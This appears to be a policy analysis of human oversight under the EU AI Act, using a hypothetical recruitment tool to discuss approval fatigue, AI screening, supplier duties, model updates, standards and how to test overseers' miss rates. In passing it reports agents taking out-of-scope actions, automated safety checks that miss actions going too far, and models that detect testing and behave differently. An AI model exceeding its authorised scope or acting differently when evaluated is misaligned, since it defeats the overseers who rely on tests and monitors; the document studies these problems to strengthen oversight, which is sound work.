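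Who sets the limits also matters. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of those actions than people who were asked to approve every step. The comparison is imperfect because some of this group joined the experiment later. Still, it suggests that the provider or employer should set the important limits, rather than individual recruiters.

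Many designers would reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, permission changes and external messages among the actions that need an explicit oversight rule. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest showing related actions together, so that a recruiter could compare all the proposed invitations at once.

Requiring human approval only for important actions works well if those actions are rare. In high-risk uses, they are often the purpose of the product. The recruitment agent's 2,000 steps include 400 decisions about whether someone gets an interview. If the recruiter reviews only those decisions and spends three minutes on each, the work still takes 20 hours.

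### Caps on volume

An employer can also limit the agent's output to what its staff can review. The agency with 30 hours of reviewer time would release 300 reports a day and hold back the other 100. After 20 working days, 2,000 reports would be waiting, nearly seven days' work for the team. The backlog is inconvenient, but managers can see it and respond, whereas they may not notice when reviewers start to skim.

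The order of review then matters. If the agency reviews the highest-ranked applicants first and fills the vacancy before reaching the rest, the tool has in effect rejected the remaining applicants without human review. Reviewing applicants in random order would avoid this but lose much of the benefit of ranking.

Naito proposes a more elaborate scheme for institutions that can't control how much they receive. It caps review time, limits submissions per verified person and requires submitters to spend more time on unusually long or complex submissions. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The result depends on assumed values, and most of the benefit disappears if submitters learn within about six years to avoid the extra time requirement. The simpler measures are more robust, and a limit per person is enough if the number of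 submissions grows but the work of reviewing each one does not.

Limiting how much each person can submit can be unfair. A journal can reasonably restrict how many papers someone submits, but a court has to hear people who have a right to bring a case. An employer that limited applications per person would need to avoid excluding people who apply often because they have been out of work for a long time.

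### AI that screens output for a person

AI can also help decide what people should read. Suppose 20 of the agency's 400 daily reports contain a serious error, and a screening model flags 16 of them and 38 sound reports. Reviewing these 54 takes 5.4 hours. If the reviewers spend their other 24.6 hours on randomly chosen reports from the rest, they will open about 19 of the 20 faulty ones on average. Without screening, they would open 15. But if the agency uses the screening model to cut review to 5.4 hours a day, nobody will read the other four faulty reports.

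Automated screening can work much better than review by tired people. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had not been randomly assigned to these modes, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

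Anthropic reports a less favourable earlier test in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The user is much better placed to judge whether they consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

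Naito objects that an AI checker needs checking too, and that a person who relies on an unverified checker is approving work that nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against trusting a checker blindly, but reviewers can verify one without repeating every check, by reading a random sample of the reports it passed and estimating how many errors it misses.

A greater risk is that people ignore what the checker finds. A third group in Yan's experiment had to decide on only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had passed to them. These included all seven out-of-scope actions, and the group still approved 46% of those seven. The requests did not explain why the action might be a problem, so a better design might have helped. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, such as an assumption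 about unclear instructions, and locate evidence that the user can verify.

### Is AI-assisted review still human oversight?

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee a high-risk system, but it does not say whether they may rely on AI to do so. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents and the European standard on human oversight was still a draft.

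A screening model that helps people decide what to read is probably compatible with Article 14. The article allows providers to build oversight measures into the system and, apart from the rule on biometric identification, does not require a person to check every output.

However, a model that screens candidate reports can't replace the human overseers. It would probably be part of the system they have to oversee, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one. The overseers would need to know how often the model misses errors, be able to open reports it has passed, and have time to do so.

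It also matters whether a rejection takes effect before a person can review it. If the screening model holds back a doubtful rejection, the applicant loses little while a person looks at it. But if the model clears a rejection that takes effect immediately, nobody has the chance to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which Article 14 requires a person to be able to do. A provider could argue that checking a sample later is proportionate, and that the screening model catches more errors than a recruiter would. That might justify using the model to reduce risk under Article 9, but it is weak evidence that a person oversaw the decision. The rejection would probably also count as solely automated under the GDPR, so the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

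## What can a provider do if another company trained the model?

The provider of a recruitment tool often hasn't trained the language model it uses. The tool sends each application to a model on another company's servers and gets text back. The provider usually can't inspect the model's parameters and may know little about the training data. It must still meet the oversight requirement, because Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes it responsible for the whole system, including parts made by other companies. The Act requires the model's supplier to help, but the information the supplier must share covers only part of what a provider needs.

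### What the supplier must disclose

Suppliers of general-purpose models have had to follow Article 53 since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations.

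The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and where applicable the data used for training and testing. An engineer who has to connect the model to other software needs most of this. Someone designing oversight needs other things:

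| What the provider needs | What the model supplier must give it under Article 53 | What the provider can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of failure | A "good understanding" of limitations, but no list of errors | Collect errors from its own tests and from employers |
| Test results | Information about the test data, but not the results | Test the model on job applications |
| Notice of changes | Up-to-date documentation, but no advance notice | Use a fixed version and negotiate a notice period |
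| Logs | Nothing specific | Record every input, output and model version in its own software |

Suppliers do have to document their evaluation results, but the documentation is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. A regulator may therefore know about a weakness that the recruitment company does not.

A provider could argue that it is entitled to more information than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and nobody can design oversight without knowing how a model typically fails. The argument is reasonable, but the model's supplier can reply that it doesn't know every use of its model, and Article 53 protects its trade secrets. The article also exempts open-source models from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk.

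Large developers publish more than the information listed in Annex XII. Their system cards report a new model's results on benchmarks and safety tests, often with known weaknesses. But a provider can't learn from a system card how often the model overlooks a nursing licence in a scanned application. Many suppliers also offer fixed, dated versions of a model and announce when they will retire them. The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, under which signatories may need to take market and technological developments into account to keep their information useful to the companies that build on their models.

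### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) could fill some of these gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The original wording covered AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds AI models, so model suppliers can no longer argue that the list excludes them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to models and make breaches punishable. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 25(4) does not apply yet.

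The paragraph does not specify what the agreement must contain. A small software company may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, and any model contract terms the AI Office publishes will be voluntary. But the supplier now has a reason to negotiate, because it can be fined for failing to make an adequate agreement.

Suppliers of open-source tools and components do not need a written agreement, but this exception expressly excludes general-purpose models. A developer that lets anyone download its model may therefore need agreements with the companies that use it in high-risk products, even if Article 53 exempts the developer from documenting the model for them. It is unclear how the developer could make these agreements, since it often doesn't know who the companies are.

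### Repurposing a finished assistant

A company that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if nobody changes the assistant's code. The threshold is less clear when the use develops informally. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. That concern is fair for the summaries, but systematically comparing candidates is much closer to a use on the high-risk list, and an employer that encourages it would struggle to argue that the assistant's purpose has not changed.

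The original provider must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the information an overseer needs. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, consistently excluding high-risk uses would also help keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no equivalent opt-out, so a supplier that prohibits high-risk uses might still owe help when its system becomes a component of a high-risk system.

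### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose a recruitment tool reports whether each applicant has a required licence. In the provider's tests, the model mostly erred by overlooking licences, so the instructions tell recruiters to check every "not met". They catch 80% of these errors but only 20% of the cases where the tool wrongly reports a licence. The supplier then replaces the model with a more accurate one behind the same interface:

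| Per 10,000 judgements | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Licence wrongly reported missing | 240 | 40 |
| Licence wrongly reported present | 60 | 160 |
| All errors | 300 | 200 |
| Errors left after human review | 96 | 136 |

The new model makes a third fewer errors, but over 40% more of them get past the recruiters, who follow instructions written for the old one. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hypothetical hospital. An update makes a surgical risk score more accurate for elderly patients, but a separate alarm system on the ward that uses the score to set its thresholds may perform worse as a result.

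The provider has to assess the tool again only if the replacement is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The licence check still has the same purpose, but the replacement probably affects compliance because the instructions now describe the tool's typical errors incorrectly, so recruiters who follow them would look for the wrong ones.

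The result therefore depends on what the provider planned. In the initial assessment, the provider could have stated that it would replace the model from time to time. It could also have specified the tests each replacement had to pass and a limit of 100 wrongly reported licences per 10,000 judgements. A replacement that met these conditions would probably not be a substantial modification. The replacement in the example would be one because it exceeds the limit. A statement that the model "may be updated" should not count as a plan, since it sets no standard for the new model.

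The Act also has an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance. It fits this case poorly because Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas here another company has replaced one finished model with a different one.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself. CERRE also cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which companies do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

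CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, because providers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid the paperwork. The argument has merit, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project and technology companies would benefit from this reading. As a safeguard, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

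This assumes the provider knows about the change. CERRE finds that the Act largely leaves open how companies in the chain should notify each other of modifications. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, notes that suppliers change weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one in use a week later.

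If a supplier unexpectedly replaces the model, the provider might argue that the supplier has become the system's provider under Article 25(1)(b). That provision applies to a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, and replacing the model could be such a modification. The argument is likely to fail if the provider chose an interface that always uses the newest model, because it accepted such changes in advance. It would be stronger if the supplier had promised a fixed version and then changed it. No court has decided the question.

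### The person nearest to the failure

When oversight fails, the easiest person to blame is the one who approved the output. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

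One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The operators believed it was closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators still received much of the blame. The recruiters in the licence example are in a similar position. They follow their instructions on what to check, but a later investigation will find their names beside the wrong approvals.

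Article 14 could make this worse if companies assume that naming an overseer settles who is responsible. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. The Act places its duties and fines on companies and public bodies, not on the overseer, and an employer that gives a recruiter no training, authority or support breaches Article 26. The risk to the recruiter comes from other sources, such as the employer's disciplinary procedures or a professional regulator.

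### How the Act divides penalties

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine applies to providers that breach Article 16, which includes the duty to design for oversight, and to deployers that breach Article 26. The Digital Omnibus added violations of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) to the breaches that carry this fine. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

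These limits reflect a company's size more than its control over the system. A software company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for a badly designed tool, while a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for assigning untrained recruiters to it. The actual fine should take account of how responsible each company is, so the retailer would not necessarily pay more.

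Regulators will often have to decide whether the system's design or the employer's use of it was at fault. Comparing employers would help. If recruiters at 18 of 20 employers miss the same kind of error, the provider has probably not enabled effective oversight. If only one employer's recruiters miss it, that employer's training or workload is the more likely cause. If the provider changed the model without updating its instructions, it would have little defence, while an employer that followed those instructions in good faith would have a fairly good one.

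Fines do not compensate a rejected applicant. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Member states must adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, which include duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that help claimants prove a defect. These rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they will help a patient injured by a faulty device more than an applicant who was denied an interview. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

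### What the provider still controls

A provider can comply without having trained the model. Overseers mostly need to know how the tool behaves on their task, and the provider can measure this from the tool's outputs. The model's supplier could provide that information only if it had tested the same tool on similar job applications. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, also recommends that deployers report problems to providers and that providers add them to the instructions for every customer. If one employer found that the tool misreads foreign licences, the provider would then warn recruiters at its other customers.

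The provider can also choose a supplier that offers fixed versions, or run an open model on its own servers, where nobody else can change it. An open model lets the provider analyse internal activations, though it may perform worse than the best commercial models. A good contract would include advance notice of changes, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and prompt warning of newly discovered failures. The provider needs that period to repeat its tests and rewrite its instructions before employers switch.

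Contracts are less effective at guaranteeing that human review is real. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, expects that until the high-risk rules apply, contracts will settle the question, if anything does. In Bauer's theoretical model, a provider promises to pay if its human fallback fails, as a way of showing that the fallback works. If a failure costs the customer €10,000 but the customer can prove only 40% of failures, the provider has to promise €25,000 for each proven failure to cover the average loss. Courts in some countries would reduce such a sum to the actual loss, and insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026, so a small provider may not be able to make a credible promise.

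The provider also can't keep using a fixed version of the model once the supplier stops running it, and may never learn why a commercial model treats two similar applicants differently. Article 16 gives the provider no exemption if a supplier refuses to provide the information or stability that oversight depends on. The provider then has to find another supplier, narrow the tool's task until the provider's own tests are enough, or not sell the tool for hiring.

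## How could anyone verify before sale that oversight will work?

Before the first sale, a provider has to conclude through a conformity assessment that people will be able to oversee its system effectively. For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the company has to agree with the result. Europe's standards bodies have not finished a standard for human oversight. Measuring how many errors overseers miss takes a bigger experiment than many providers will want to pay for.

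### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Article 43 of the Act determines who does the checking. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace the rules for each kind of high-risk system. In outline:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and all other uses in Annex III except biometrics | The provider |
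| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law names, usually a notified body |

A notified body is an outside organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the regulator takes over this role if a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

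The provider of a recruitment tool therefore assesses itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping) complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A regulator can ask for the documentation later, but nobody outside the provider has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

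Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise internal control because it involves examining the quality management system only once. They argue that a single inspection is little guide to a system whose behaviour is hard to predict, so someone should also check over time whether the company follows its own procedures. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets outside assessors, so it is not surprising that they prefer more outside assessment. Still, their criticism seems right for human oversight in particular, because nobody can tell from a file how attentive recruiters will be in their third month of using a tool.

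A notified body would not solve this by itself. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, and may test the AI system, but it also needs a way to tell whether oversight is effective, which standards are supposed to provide.

### Which standards exist

A provider doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but has a strong incentive to. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system which follows it complies with the law. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, as the Commission noted when it requested standards under the Act.

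So far, the main result is EN 18286, a standard on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert. It changes little for human oversight because it mainly supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC claims in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". Even a provider that follows it fully gets no presumption that its overseers can do their job.

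The 2025 draft does oblige companies to organise the work. Its contents, listed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), include clauses on verification and validation, changes to AI systems, and monitoring after sale. But the draft defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". That definition is reasonable for a management system but poor for oversight, because a provider that planned for recruiters to catch a third of the errors would count as fully effective if they did.

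The standard for human oversight is still a draft. It was originally planned as part of prEN 18229-1, a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight that AESIA still listed as under development in December 2025. The committee has since split that document. According to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1 now covers only logging, Part 2 covers transparency, and Part 3 (prEN 18229-3) covers human oversight. According to the German standards institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 3 has a publication date of 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October.

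The draft is for sale, but its table of contents is public. It sorts oversight measures into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Some clauses cover how quickly a person must react, what to do if a person can't intervene in real time, and "overload and conflict". Others cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state. A clause called "Limitations on residual risk" appears under the measures that deployers carry out, which suggests that providers will not be able to leave every remaining problem to their customers.

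The most relevant heading is "Testing for automation bias". If the clause is kept, a provider could hardly comply just by printing a warning about the bias. But the clauses on awareness of the bias, testing for it and helping people interpret output all begin on the same page, so the testing clause must be short. No heading mentions a minimum hit rate or the size of a test. Providers may therefore learn that they have to test their overseers, but not what result is good enough.

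They may also learn it late. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the oversight standard would arrive in August 2027, less than four months before the rules for hiring tools take effect. The international standards bodies are also preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Comments on that draft closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). But international guidance creates no presumption of conformity under EU law unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

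### What checklists and experiments can show

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall between two extremes. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias. At the other end, researchers have overseers use the system for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should.

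A checklist is inexpensive to use, and different auditors should get similar answers. It is also good at finding missing features, such as a control that lets a recruiter stop the tool, but it can't show that anything on the list works. DLA Piper describes how, in practice, a governance document can put a person in the loop while the actual workflow gives that person little time, information or authority. Adding items doesn't fix this problem, and Langer and colleagues point out that the list has no natural end. It could specify the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift, and so on.

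Experiments can measure whether people oversee a system effectively, which is what Article 14 requires. They can also compare designs, for example by testing whether recruiters catch more errors with links to the sources or with highlighted text. But someone trained in psychology or a related field has to design them and interpret the results, which is expensive for a small software company. One experiment rarely settles a question, and its result may not hold for other overseers or tasks. It is also unclear how often a provider should repeat an experiment, for instance whether a change of staff is reason enough.

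The paper suggests combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems the wrong basis for deciding when to experiment, because buttons and certificates are the easiest things to check, and a provider that has all of them might never reach the experiment. It would be better to use the checklist to decide whether a system is ready for testing, and the level of risk to decide how much testing it needs.

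Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring providers to set thresholds before testing. A provider that writes down "recruiters must catch at least 80% of invented qualifications" before the experiment can't easily claim afterwards that its threshold was 55%.

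### Seven checks for Article 14, and none of them a test

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the Act into a list of technical checks, and it shows how far human oversight lags behind the other requirements. It divides the law into eleven requirements and assigns verification methods to each, drawing on existing standards, an auditors' manual and research papers. Each method is classed as either a control, which checks processes, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

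For Article 14 they list seven methods:

- manual override, meaning that a person can take control at any time;
- supervisory control, meaning that operators can supervise the system and intervene;
- defined and documented oversight within the organisation;
- informed consent from users;
- adjustable user preferences;
- a way for users to switch AI functions on or off; and
- tamper-evident logs.

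All seven methods listed for Article 14 are controls, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness are tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks. None of the Article 14 methods measures automation bias or counts the errors that overseers catch. Consent, preferences and the on-off switch are worthwhile protections for the people who use a system, but they have little to do with whether a recruiter notices an invented licence.

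Supervisory control comes closest to what the law requires, because an assessor has to judge whether operators "are able to" supervise. Judging this properly would take an experiment, even though the mapping classes supervisory control as a control. The mapping is presented as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so it would be unfair to read it as a claim that controls are enough. But it does show that an assessor looking for established ways to test human oversight will find few.

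### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a provider decides to run the experiment. It plants n errors in its tool's summaries, and the recruiters catch every one. Their true miss rate, the share of errors they would miss in the long run, may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

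(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that recruiters miss fewer than 1% of errors, the provider therefore needs them to catch all of about 300 planted errors. One miss raises the number to about 470, and two raise it to about 630.

Judging by the experiments so far, few overseers of generative models will miss only one error in a hundred. A limit of 20% is more realistic, and catching all the errors in a test of 14 would be enough to demonstrate it. But recruiters who truly miss 15%, and so should pass, would catch all 14 only about one time in ten. A larger test allows some misses. If recruiters miss 30 errors out of 200, their measured miss rate is 15% and the upper limit on their true rate is just under 20%.

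These figures assume that every result is independent. In practice, one careful recruiter catches most errors and one careless recruiter misses many, so 20 results from the same person tell the provider less than 20 results from different people. The usual correction is:

effective number of errors = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of errors each person sees, and ρ measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. If ten recruiters see 20 errors each and ρ is 0.1, the 200 errors carry only as much information as 69 independent ones. Testing more people adds more information than giving the same people more files.

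The provider could wait for the tool to make its own errors instead of planting them. If 1% of outputs contain an error, collecting 300 takes about 30,000 outputs, or 1,500 hours of review at three minutes each. Someone also has to find out which outputs were wrong, and this can bias the result. Suppose experts recheck all 30,000 and find only 200 of the 300 errors. If the recruiters caught 160 of those 200 but only 20 of the 100 that the experts missed, the provider would report a hit rate of 80% when the true figure is 60%.

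Planting errors avoids this, because the provider knows where they are. It also saves a great deal of time, but only by making errors more common than they will be in use:

| Share of outputs with an error | Outputs needed for 300 errors | Review time at three minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 5% | 6,000 | 300 hours |
| 20% | 1,500 | 75 hours |
| 50% | 600 | 30 hours |

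People tend to check less carefully when errors are rare, so the smaller tests at the bottom of the table probably overstate how many errors overseers would catch in practice. A provider that wants a realistic test needs most of the 30,000 outputs. Testing at an error rate of about 5% may be a tolerable compromise, provided that nobody presents the result as the hit rate to expect at 1%.

### Why a good result may not carry over

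Planted errors also differ in kind from real ones. Whoever plants them has to think of them first, and the easiest to think of, such as a false date or an invented degree, are often the easiest to spot. In the emissions experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, participants caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of errors of definition. At those rates, they would catch about 77% of the errors in a test with nine simple slips for every error of definition. If seven in ten of the errors in actual use were errors of definition, they would catch about 46%.

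Under internal control, the company both writes and marks the test, so it has a reason to choose easy errors. A better and more realistic test would show the recruiters mistakes that the company's own model made in trials, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. It would still leave out any error that nobody noticed in the trials.

A provider can plant an error only where there is an agreed right answer, and judgements about emphasis often lack one. The provider could keep only the cases on which a panel agrees, but that would remove the cases where oversight is hardest. Fairness is also hard to test because, as Langer and colleagues stress, no system can satisfy every definition of it at once. The provider therefore has to tell its customers which definition it tested.

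Some unfairness appears only as a pattern across many files. To test whether an employer's auditor would notice that a tool marks down older applicants, the provider has to build that bias into a whole batch of applications. Each batch counts as one planted error, so at 400 applications per batch, a test with 300 errors would need 120,000 applications. Software can generate most of them, and the auditor would look at summary statistics instead of reading files, but few providers will run more than a handful of such trials. That is enough to reveal an auditor who never notices anything, but too few to establish a low miss rate.

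The result is also specific to the model, interface, people and workload tested. A new model version can change which errors occur, and a new workplace can change the interface, people and workload. For example, the provider may have tested experienced recruiters who worked in a quiet room and knew they were being watched, while the customer gives the job to a trainee with 400 files and one afternoon. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so the outputs in the experiment may not be typical either.

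An employer could run its own short test before relying on the tool, by planting twenty errors and counting how many its recruiters catch. A test this small can expose a serious problem. If the provider's recruiters caught 80% and the employer's catch eight out of twenty, something is wrong with the training, the workload or the original test. A good result proves little, since even a perfect score only shows that the miss rate is below about 14%.

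### Green's case against relying on oversight

If overseers are this hard to test, perhaps the law should not rely on them. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviewed 41 policies, mostly laws and official guidance. He wrote that the available evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require of them. He concluded that the policies therefore do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, create a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to human overseers.

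Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies that want to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using one at all and show with empirical evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The proposal fits public bodies better than private employers, since a furniture company would not be expected to hold a public consultation on its recruitment software. But the demand for evidence applies equally well to private providers, and most experiments on generative models since 2021 have made that demand look more reasonable. It also answers the objection that human recruiters are unreliable too. Their unreliability may be a good reason to use the tool, but it is not evidence that they will correct the tool's mistakes.

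Taken literally, though, the demand could keep a tool off the market because nobody had tested its overseers thoroughly enough, even if the tool would do less harm than the process it replaces. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. Some forms of oversight also need very little evidence about people; for example, an engineer can show in an afternoon that a stop control works.

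### Matching the test to the risk

Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, which suggests a less drastic rule: the more a provider relies on its overseers to make the system safe, the more evidence it needs that they can do so. The calculation starts from the errors that get through:

errors that remain = outputs × error rate × miss rate

Suppose a provider decides that at most 40 serious errors per 10,000 summaries may remain after review. (The Act gives no such number, so the provider would have to defend it.) How well the recruiters must perform then depends on how good the tool is:

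| Summaries with a serious error | Highest acceptable miss rate | Planted errors needed if recruiters miss none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 |
| 3% | 13% | 21 |
| 10% | 4% | 74 |

The last column is a minimum, and a provider should plan for several times as many errors because some recruiters will miss some. The pattern matters more than the exact figures. A provider can often reduce how much it has to prove by improving the tool, for example with software that checks every quotation, and testing software without people costs much less than testing people. At 0.3%, the tool would stay within the limit even if the recruiters noticed nothing, so the provider's case for safety would not depend on their vigilance. Article 14 would still apply, and recruiters would still need to be able to override and stop the tool.

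This answers the more persuasive half of Green's argument. A provider may not rely on a 60% hit rate it has never measured, but it may sell a tool whose safety does not depend on that figure. The rule works less well for discrimination, because all 40 errors could affect the same group. The provider would need a separate limit for each group it can identify, each backed by its own evidence.

### Testing with real applicants before sale

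A provider can also get evidence by testing its system in real workplaces before sale. Article 60 allows this for systems in Annex III, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to products under Annex I. The provider needs a regulator's approval and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, the informed consent of the people affected. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Tests can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length.

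For the recruitment tool, three employers could use it for several months while a second team assesses the same applicants without seeing its recommendations. The provider would learn how recruiters behave under normal workloads, with errors occurring at their real rate. The second team's decision would count whenever it differed from the recruiters', which would protect applicants. This is expensive because every application needs two assessments, and employers who volunteer may be more conscientious than later customers.

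After that, the provider could sell to a few employers first and expand only if the results hold up. This limits the number of people harmed if the test was misleading. The system must still meet every legal requirement when the first customer buys it, so the provider can't use early sales as a substitute for testing oversight.

### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. That includes compliance with Article 14, so tracking the model's accuracy alone is not enough. The European Parliament and Council dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply.

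Monitoring after sale can supply data that a test before sale can't. If 50 employers each plant 20 errors a month, the provider gets 1,000 results a month from ordinary recruiters. Employers can protect applicants by planting the errors in practice files or by disclosing them immediately afterwards. The results show the provider which kinds of error recruiters miss and whether one employer is doing much worse than the rest.

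Planting even 20 errors a month can reveal a decline in oversight at a single employer. Suppose its recruiters normally miss 20% of planted errors, and the provider investigates whenever they miss eight or more out of 20. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, this rule would trigger a needless investigation in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubled to 40%, the provider would have a 58% chance of noticing in the first month and an 83% chance of noticing within two.

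Monitoring has two weaknesses. The data come from employers, who may not want to use staff time on planted errors or tell a supplier how badly their recruiters did, so the provider should agree on both in the sales contract. Monitoring also finds problems only after people have been exposed to them, and an applicant who loses an interview because of a false summary will usually never find out, let alone report it.

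The provider should therefore decide before the sale what result would make it suspend the tool, and put that figure in the technical documentation. Otherwise it will choose the figure when it has paying customers and a reason to set it low.
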